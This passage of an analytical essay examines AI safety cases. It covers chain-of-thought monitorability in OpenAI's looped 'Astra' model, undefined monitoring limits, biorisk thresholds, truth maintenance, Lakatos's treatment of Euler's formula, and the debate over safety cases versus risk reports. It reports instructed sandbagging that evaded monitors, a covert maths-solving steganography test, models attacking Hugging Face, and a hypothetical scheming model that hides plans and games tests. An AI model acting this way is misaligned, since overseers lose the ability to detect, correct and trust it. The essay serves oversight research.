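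*a* + *r* × *b* + *c*.

A model with 8 layers before the loop, 16 in it and 8 after it runs 32 layers in sequence with one pass through the loop, 64 with three passes and 1,040 with 64 passes. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a small model of this kind and could choose the number of passes after training it. Schulz and Korbak and colleagues both cited that work as an example of what to watch for.

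Developers have a good commercial reason to use looped models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that these models have matched ordinary ones in studies while using 50% to 90% less computing power.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning readable. He said the depth of its current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He thought chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder, but for reasons unrelated to the architecture. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 list, who had since joined OpenAI, agreed. He attributed the decline to a jump in the model's intelligence, not to its architecture or to direct training pressure on its reasoning.

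Raschka, an outside specialist in language models, thought this was technically plausible, pointing out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress a chain of thought. It lets the model do more computation between one word and the next, but so would making the model larger. A 32-layer model that runs every layer twice has the same depth as a 64-layer model that runs each layer once.

OpenAI could test its explanation by running versions of the same model with different numbers of passes and measuring how well each does without written reasoning. If performance barely changed, the loops would be an unlikely cause. Without such a result, outsiders rely mainly on the company's word.

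The critics mostly worried about what would come next. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the technique "potentially reckless" and noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Adding passes to a looped model can be much easier than training a deeper one, so a developer under competitive pressure could find it hard to stop at a few extra passes.

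Whether Astra meets Schulz's definition depends on how one reads "arbitrary". A looped architecture can in principle make any number of passes, and Schulz says that a model counts if it writes words but also feeds continuous activations back into earlier layers. He also discusses Geiping and colleagues' model as an example of reasoning without words. But OpenAI limits the number of passes in Astra, and a model that can make only a few isn't making an arbitrary number. The answer may depend on whether Astra could run with more passes than OpenAI allows, which OpenAI didn't make clear in its September statements.

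The narrower reading fits the definition's purpose better, because Schulz's safety case needs some limit on how far a model can reason before it writes anything down. Capping the number of passes raises that limit but doesn't remove it.

Astra arrived two months after the market's July deadline, and the next deadline is 1 January 2027. Whoever resolves the market will have to choose a reading after the event, which a definition in advance is supposed to prevent. A number, such as twice the depth of GPT-4, would have worked better than "arbitrary". Such a number mattered to Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who first called the report very bad if true, then decided that the architecture was less bad than he had assumed once Pachocki said how deep the model was.

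Astra doesn't clearly fit the other definitions either. AISI found that it writes in a compressed style and uses more unclear phrases than earlier models, but that people can generally follow its reasoning. OpenAI tested for steganography by telling Astra to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while doing a programming job. Astra solved them, but a monitor that could read everything caught it every time. So chain-of-thought monitorability fell substantially in a leading model without any of the events in Schulz's markets clearly happening.

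### Was anyone bound to act?

Even if Astra had plainly met the definition, nothing in the 2025 papers would have required OpenAI to respond. Korbak and colleagues wrote that developers "might consider" whether to use an architecture that made reasoning unreadable, and then explain their decision when they released the model. They also suggested that developers might prefer an earlier version of the model if monitorability fell during training. These are recommendations, and Pachocki was one of the people who made them.

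Schulz stated that if tests show a model can encode its reasoning, the developer must either give up safety cases based on chain-of-thought monitoring or retrain the model with less of the pressure that caused the problem. But this rule only covers what a sound argument requires, so it doesn't apply to a developer that never made such a safety case.

Some of the reporting is less voluntary in Europe, where the EU's code of practice turns the 2025 paper's request for monitorability reports into a filing to the EU's AI Office (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). The filing gives the regulator information about monitorability, but the duty to report a decline does not require anyone to reverse it.

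### OpenAI's unnamed limit

When OpenAI released Astra, it said that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. This is more than Korbak and colleagues had asked for, because it commits the company to refusing something. But OpenAI didn't say what the limit was. It promised to share more about its approach in the coming months.

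OpenAI also didn't say which measure the limit applies to. Astra's monitorability had fallen by the company's chain-of-thought measure but risen by its measure based on actions alone. The company said that monitoring doesn't have to rely on chains of thought, so a decline in one method might not count if another made up for it.

One number also can't cover every kind of misbehaviour. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server, a monitor that read everything caught every successful attack. Astra's sandbagging was much harder to catch. When OpenAI told it to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought detected this on fewer than 11% of the affected questions, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of the monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice caught almost none of this sandbagging by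 either model, even when they weren't trying to hide it. Its detection rate on this kind of test can hardly fall further, so a limit on future losses wouldn't improve it. OpenAI would have to set a minimum detection rate and then find a way to reach it.

One of OpenAI's experiments offers some reassurance about using a monitorability score for this purpose. A model that wanted to stay within the limit might make its reasoning look more open during tests. OpenAI asked Astra to be more monitorable on a set of coding tasks, and Astra couldn't raise its score. It could lower the score when asked, but a lower score would only make the company more cautious. This was only one set of tasks, and a later model might be able to raise its score too.

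OpenAI also didn't say what it would do if it found a decline. To "not accept" one could mean refusing to release the model, going back to an earlier version, or stopping the training of larger ones. Pachocki wrote three days after the release that OpenAI would hold back further scaling "as needed", which doesn't specify when it would do so. He also argued that voluntary commitments should become required safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies, but an auditor couldn't enforce this limit until someone defined it.

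### Thresholds that developers do publish

Developers can be much more specific when the argument is about a model's abilities. OpenAI uses four tests to decide whether a model might give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and it bases the thresholds on how human experts perform.

| What the test measures | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
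| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

These conditions have all four parts. OpenAI runs the tests, compares the scores with the thresholds and keeps stronger safeguards on models that might be dangerous. The last column shows why a rule for ambiguous results is useful. Astra refused so many questions in the third test that its raw score fell below the threshold, but OpenAI has consistently counted refusals as successes to avoid underestimating a model. This put Astra above the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as potentially dangerous.

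The company still has some freedom to change its mind. It calls the thresholds indicative, says that laboratory studies could overturn the conclusion, and is considering retiring two of the tests because models may have reached the limit of what those tests can measure.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came closer to stating a defeat condition for chain-of-thought evidence. Its February 2025 version described two levels of what the company calls instrumental reasoning. At the first, a model is stealthy and situationally aware enough that the company can no longer rule out its undermining human control, so automated monitoring of its reasoning becomes necessary. At the second, monitoring is no longer enough to rule this out, and the company was still researching what to do in that case.

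A developer can also commit to reassessing its models even if nothing seems wrong. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to doing this after a fourfold increase in effective computing power in risky areas, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Such a schedule ensures that reassessment happens, but the company still has to say which findings would defeat its argument.

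Reopening a safety argument can lead to less caution. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another company released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the decision publicly.

### What if the important finding is one that nobody listed?

One objection is that people can name only the findings they have thought of, and the most damaging ones may be surprises. Schulz concedes that his list of the pressures on chains of thought is probably incomplete and expects new ones to emerge.

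Astra partly supports the objection. OpenAI now connects much of the decline to models getting better at predicting text, which isn't among the four threats Korbak and colleagues listed as developments to watch. They did warn, in a section on the limitations of monitoring, that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models became able to do more internally.

A developer can rely less on foresight by attaching conditions to assumptions instead of causes. The 28-minute threshold would have worked whether Astra's silent reasoning improved because of loops, better training data or something nobody had considered. Checking a condition about what the model could do without writing would have required only a measurement, whereas people would have argued over definitions if the condition had been about looped architectures.

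A developer can also promise in advance to reopen its safety argument whenever a measurement falls outside a forecast range. Outside researchers had predicted that models might reach a time horizon of 7 minutes without written reasoning by 2028, and Astra passed that mark in 2026. A developer that had made this promise would have reopened its argument without needing to know why the forecast failed.

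The drawback is false alarms. If a developer forecasts a range for each of 20 independent results, and each range has a 10% chance of missing, the probability of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Widening the ranges so that each misses only 1% of the time lowers that probability to about 18%, but the developer will then overlook more of the surprises that matter.

Neither approach helps with an assumption that nobody has written down or measured. To cover such assumptions, the developer can add a condition that the whole safety case must be reopened after any serious incident that no indicator warned of, since such an incident would show that something was missing from the list. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said the company had mistakenly thought its sandboxes were good enough to stop models from doing outside harm during tests. OpenAI afterwards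 imposed stricter controls on training and testing, and later paused work that didn't meet its new safeguards for Astra.

But a condition like this takes effect only after something has gone wrong. It is useful for incidents that a company and its victims can recover from. It would come too late for a catastrophe, so the developer needs conditions that near misses or failed assumptions can trigger before one happens.

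## When is a narrower claim a correction, and when is it an evasion?

Once a defeat condition has triggered, or an unexpected result has falsified an assumption, the developer has to decide what to claim instead. A narrower claim may be what the remaining evidence supports. It may also let the developer keep selling the same model while promising less about it. A correction and an evasion can have the same wording, so readers have to judge by what the developer can show and what it does next.

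### Four ways to restate a claim

The developer in the invented hacking example claimed that its model could not break into a defended company network. The developer can narrow this claim in four ways.

A developer could claim only that the model won't break into an outside network while it runs on servers with no outside connection. They would then need evidence about cables and firewalls, but no longer about the model's effort.

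A narrower claim could add a condition that is checked while the model is in use. For example, it might cover only sessions in which a separate program has confirmed that the model has no hacking tools, and the service would end any other session. The condition "if the model was trying during the tests" is different, because it concerns the past and nobody can check it during a session.

A narrower claim could replace an assumption with a bound, as OpenAI had to do when it discovered that graders had seen some of its models' reasoning.

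Or it could withdraw the claim. When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that a given model's biological risk is low, though it can't argue strongly that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In cases like this it has put the stricter safeguards in place anyway.

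### Keeping track of what depends on what

A developer with one claim and five assumptions can trace the effects of a negative result by hand, but a developer with hundreds of claims needs a record of which assumptions support each one. Computer scientists have built truth maintenance systems (TMS) to keep such records for programs that reason from guesses. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a version that suits safety arguments.

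Earlier systems kept one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so when two assumptions clashed, the program had to drop one before continuing. De Kleer's system labels each statement with the smallest sets of assumptions from which the program can derive it. When the program finds that some assumptions can't all be true, it records them as a "nogood" and deletes from the labels every set that contains all of them. A statement keeps its support as long as its label has at least one set left.

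In one of de Kleer's examples, A implies b, C implies d, and A and C together imply e. Adding the fact that b and d can't both be true makes {A, C} a nogood. The label of e contained only that set, so e loses its support, while b still has {A} and d still has {C}. The contradiction eliminates only e, whereas in classical logic it would allow one to prove anything.

Now suppose the hacking developer relies on five assumptions. Three are effort, realism and scoring, as defined before. The fourth, "drill", concerns the developer's monitor, which shuts down any break-in, and assumes that the tests of this monitor resembled real use. The fifth, "isolation", is that the developer's servers have no outside connection.

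| Claim | Sets that support it | Sets left if effort is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't break into a company network. | {effort, realism, scoring} | none |
| The model can't get past the monitor. | {effort, drill} | none |
| The model won't break into an outside network from the developer's servers. | {effort, realism, scoring}; {effort, drill}; {isolation} | {isolation} |
| The model can find flaws in software. | {scoring} | {scoring} |

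The third claim seemed to have three separate arguments behind it, but two of them shared an assumption and failed together. Only the isolation argument still supports the claim, so the developer should now check its network connections carefully.

If the developer had learned only that effort and realism can't both be true, the program would delete {effort, realism, scoring} and keep {effort, drill}. That is logically correct, since effort may be the true one. But effort has become less likely, and a label has no place to record this. (The program stores only the smallest sets because the number of combinations doubles with each new assumption, and passes a billion at thirty.)

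### What a condition costs

Suppose a claim is 99% likely to be true when five assumptions all hold, and each assumption is 95% likely, independently of the others. Then

P(all five hold) = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774

P(claim) ≥ 0.99 × 0.774 ≈ 0.77.

The claim could still be true when an assumption fails, so its real probability may be anywhere from 77% to 99%. But the developer's argument guarantees only 77%. If the developer advertises 99%, it is giving the probability that the claim is true when the assumptions hold, while customers care about the overall probability.

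Adding conditions can make almost any claim more certain. For example, "If the model is safe, it is safe" has a probability of 1. A developer that publishes a conditional claim should therefore also state how likely those conditions are to hold.

A developer that narrows a safety claim should also state what share of the risk now falls outside it, which may be quite different from the share of use. Suppose 80% of the expected harm comes from the 5% of sessions in which the model has hacking tools. If the developer restricts its claim to the other sessions, the claim covers 95% of the use but only 20% of the risk.

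Safety engineers have a procedure that keeps someone responsible for the risk a narrower claim leaves out. As Feakins and colleagues describe it, the developer documents the residual risk, which is whatever it could not remove, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. In Britain the standard is "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner to stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

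A definition can also narrow a claim. Clymer and colleagues limit their framework to catastrophes, which they describe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who decides this.

### Euler's formula and its exceptions

Mathematicians spent much of the nineteenth century working out how to narrow the claim that a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. Leonhard Euler had noticed the pattern by 1750. In 1811, Augustin-Louis Cauchy published the proof that Lakatos gives to his imaginary teacher. Almost immediately, Simon Lhuilier published exceptions, including the hollow cube. He got the idea for the hollow cube from a friend's mineral collection, where some crystals contained others.

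Baskent (2012), in *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics*, identifies three main strategies in Lakatos's account: monster-barring, exception-barring and lemma-incorporation. A picture frame shows how they differ. A square frame made from four mitred pieces of wood has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 0.

A monster-barrer changes the definition so that the frame isn't a polyhedron. In 1890, Ernest de Jonquières proposed that, for a true polyhedron, every point in space must lie on some plane that cuts the solid in a single polygon. A plane through the hole in the frame always produces two. But his definition also ruled out some dented solids for which the formula is true. In the classroom, a pupil tired of such definitions sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which the formula gives 2. The mathematician Baltzer had seriously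 proposed this in 1860. Under that definition, no polyhedron could contradict the formula, but nobody could use it to predict anything about a new solid.

In exception-barring, one accepts the frame as a genuine counterexample and excludes it. One can exclude each kind of exception as it turns up (no cavities, no tunnels), but then one never knows whether the list is complete. Or one can restrict the claim to convex solids, which have no dents or holes, but this also excludes many solids for which the formula works. Neither approach explains why the formula fails.

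Lemma-incorporation turns the failed step of the proof into a condition of the theorem, as with the hollow cube. The frame's surface can't be stretched flat either, so the same condition excludes it. But the theorem is still false with this condition. A large cube with a small cube in the middle of its top meets the condition, because its surface can be stretched flat. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, and 16 − 24 + 11 is 3, not 2.

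This time the proof fails at the second step, drawing lines across the faces until only triangles are left. That step relies on each new line adding one edge and one face. But the top of the large cube is now a square ring, and a line from its inner boundary to its outer boundary doesn't divide it. That line adds an edge and no face, giving 16 − 25 + 11 = 2. The theorem therefore needs a second condition, that no face is a ring.

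The search for a repair also led to a useful discovery. As *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out, the formula picks out the polyhedra that are homeomorphic to a sphere, meaning their surfaces can be deformed into one. (The second condition is still needed because of the ring-shaped face.) Mathematicians had learned something about solids in general that they could not have learned from Baltzer's definition.

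### Tests for an evasion

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that scientists may save a theory by changing an auxiliary hypothesis only if the change makes the theory easier to test. Under this rule, astronomers could explain Uranus's unexpected orbit by proposing an unknown planet, because they could work out where to look for it, but not by proposing an undetectable one.

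Lakatos later applied a similar standard to whole series of changes. A series is progressive if the changes predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they only accommodate what people already knew. He refused to set a deadline for abandoning a degenerating theory, since it can recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a deadline, nobody can use the standard to decide when to give up, which is also a problem for a regulator who can't wait indefinitely.

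One standard for judging a restated safety claim is whether it predicts anything new. When defenders of chain-of-thought evidence narrowed their claim to tasks that require written steps, they implied that models would write out their working for difficult hints. METR's experiment found that they did, so the narrower claim was a correction. OpenAI's restated claim for GPT-6 Astra also makes predictions, but it relies mostly on tests the company had already run, so it hasn't yet met this standard to the same extent.

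Even monster-barring can be a correction. If the developer in the hacking example dismisses the sandbagging experiment because of the notice about restrictions, it is predicting that similar models will try their best without the notice. If it runs the experiment without the notice and the models do try their best, the dismissal was justified.

Someone also has to be able to check the condition in the new claim, preferably before any harm occurs and without relying on the company that benefits. "The model is safe unless a customer has bad intentions" fails this test because customers can hide their intentions. The stability condition in debate is easier to check, since researchers could at least measure stability on small questions.

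Whether a narrower claim is a correction or an evasion also depends on what happens to the decision that the old claim supported. In the hacking example, that decision was to sell the model. The narrower claim is a correction if the developer stops selling the model or disconnects it from outside networks, but an evasion, even though it is true, if the developer keeps selling the model without finding another argument for doing so.

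### When distrust should spread further

The method assumes that when one assumption proves false, the others can still be relied on. One serious reason to doubt this is that several assumptions may fail from the same cause. A model that was secretly pursuing its own goals might sandbag on capability tests, behave well whenever it recognised a test, and leave its plans out of its chain of thought. A developer who discovered one of these behaviours should also trust the other two kinds of evidence less.

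Take five assumptions that are each 95% likely. If they are independent and one turns out to be false, the chance that the other four are all true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Now suppose there is a 4% chance of a shared cause that would make each assumption fail with probability 0.8, and that without it each fails with probability 0.01875. Each is still 95% likely:

0.04 × 0.2 + 0.96 × 0.98125 = 0.95.

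Before any of the five fails, the shared cause makes the case look better, raising the chance that all five are true from 77% to 87%. But once one has failed, there is a 64% chance that the shared cause is present, and the chance that the other four are all true drops to about 33%.

The false assumption may also be one that nobody stated. If so, and we blame a stated assumption instead, the narrower claim still depends on the false one.

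Finally, repeated narrowing is evidence against the method itself. Suppose claims based on a sound kind of safety evidence need narrowing in 20% of years, claims based on an unsound kind need it in 70%, and a regulator starts out 80% confident that a given kind is sound. The regulator's confidence should fall to 53% after one year in which the claims needed narrowing, and to 9% after three such years in a row.

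All three arguments justify some extra distrust, but not equal distrust of everything. Once somebody names a shared cause, the developer can treat it like any other assumption, adding "the model isn't pursuing its own goals" to every set that depends on it and checking which claims would survive without it. The claim that rests on isolated servers would survive. For unstated assumptions, the developer can set aside some probability for "something we haven't thought of". If it sets aside 10%, the guaranteed 0.77 becomes about 0.69.

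The number of times a claim has been narrowed is an imperfect guide to its reliability, because it depends on how hard people have looked for faults. A claim that nobody tests never gets narrowed. Euler's formula was narrowed several times, and the final theorem is more trustworthy as a result. The regulator should therefore ask how well the narrower claims held up against later attempts to break them. By this standard, chain-of-thought evidence has a mixed record, since the narrower claim passed METR's test but covers fewer tasks as models improve.

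### Does writing a safety case make matters worse?

Two groups of critics think that AI safety cases, as developers now write them, invite evasion. They disagree about the remedy.

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. The usual justification for AI safety cases is that they have worked in dangerous industries, but this is a weak reason if developers don't use those industries' methods. For example, they object that the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues supports one claim about new kinds of cyberattack with evidence but no argument. Their main complaint is that developers start from a finished model. This is relevant to evasion because a developer that starts there can respond to a bad result by rewording its claim, whereas one that had tracked hazards from the beginning could go back and change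 the training.

Feakins and colleagues don't accuse AI researchers of wanting automatic approval, and they credit the field with rigorous evaluation methods. Some of the work they criticise does discuss development, if briefly. The debate safety case by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues goes further, since its first claim is about what training has done to the model. A more basic difficulty is that AI developers often can't say how a training choice will affect a model's behaviour, whereas aircraft engineers know fairly well how a design choice affects the chance of a crash. A fuller record of choices would therefore help less in AI. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods to transfer badly for similar reasons, but think hazard logs and residual risk assessments would still be useful.

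Long experience didn't prevent one of the worst safety cases on record. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. The aircraft's safety case, outsourced in 2004–05, had concluded that it was safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the inquiry, blamed a culture of "paper safety" in which people produced long documents, assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and missed obvious risks. His review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence, among others, considered risk cases and rejected them.

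Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a similar argument about AI. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that asking researchers to write a safety case commits them to arguing that a model is safe. The company would want the document to make it look good and very probably wouldn't stop if the argument failed. He prefers a risk report that gives the strongest evidence on both sides and that outsiders without a conflict of interest can review.

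Greenblatt also doubts that companies will make a high-assurance safety case for AI that outperforms top human experts. He has put the chance below 20% if such AI arrives within four years. By high assurance he means something like a total existential risk below 0.25%. Even if the evidence looked very favourable, he might still see a 3% chance that the AI was scheming, and the company would have to reduce that risk by another factor of about twelve. It would also have to protect the model from the most capable governments' hackers. He doesn't expect companies that can't do all this to pause, and he thinks a relatively responsible company probably shouldn't pause alone.

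The best reply, which Greenblatt raises himself, is about the burden of proof. When there is little evidence either way, "the company can't show that this is safe" suggests stopping, while "nobody has shown that this is dangerous" suggests going ahead. A company that only has to report evidence of danger can also avoid looking for it. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but he expects a demand for safety cases to produce bad ones, and he doubts that pointing out their faults would lead to strong action. He would allow a safety case inside the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

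Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already collects evidence of risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt has therefore described bad practice. The Nimrod example suggests that people can do safety cases badly even where they know how to do them well. Supporters of safety cases also point out that spelling out an argument can expose failures too rare to appear in tests. Calling the document a risk report may not change much, since a company under pressure to look safe can write a misleading risk report too.

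### A promise that Anthropic narrowed

Anthropic has since partly made the change that Greenblatt recommended. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required stricter safeguards for models above certain levels of ability. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said that one company acting alone might find the highest safeguards impossible to achieve, and cited a RAND report that calls the strongest level of security "currently not possible".

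Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, describes pressure inside the company that supports Greenblatt's worry about bias. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that declaring a model over the next threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. He expects honesty to be easier in a risk report, which only has to describe the risk, however large it is.

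Others saw the change as a broken promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment and saying that outsiders should hold the company to it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

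The new policy gives outsiders more to check because it requires a risk report every three to six months, with external review in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps both provisions. The August report, for example, disclosed new estimates of how often graders had seen models' reasoning.

The revision does worse on the decision the old policy was supposed to govern. The old policy made further development depend on safeguards, at least on paper, while the new one lets Anthropic describe a high risk and continue. Karnofsky would reply that no leading company was going to pause for long on its own. If he is right, the revision corrected a false impression about what Anthropic would do, but anyone who had counted on a pause, such as a regulator, now needs some other protection.
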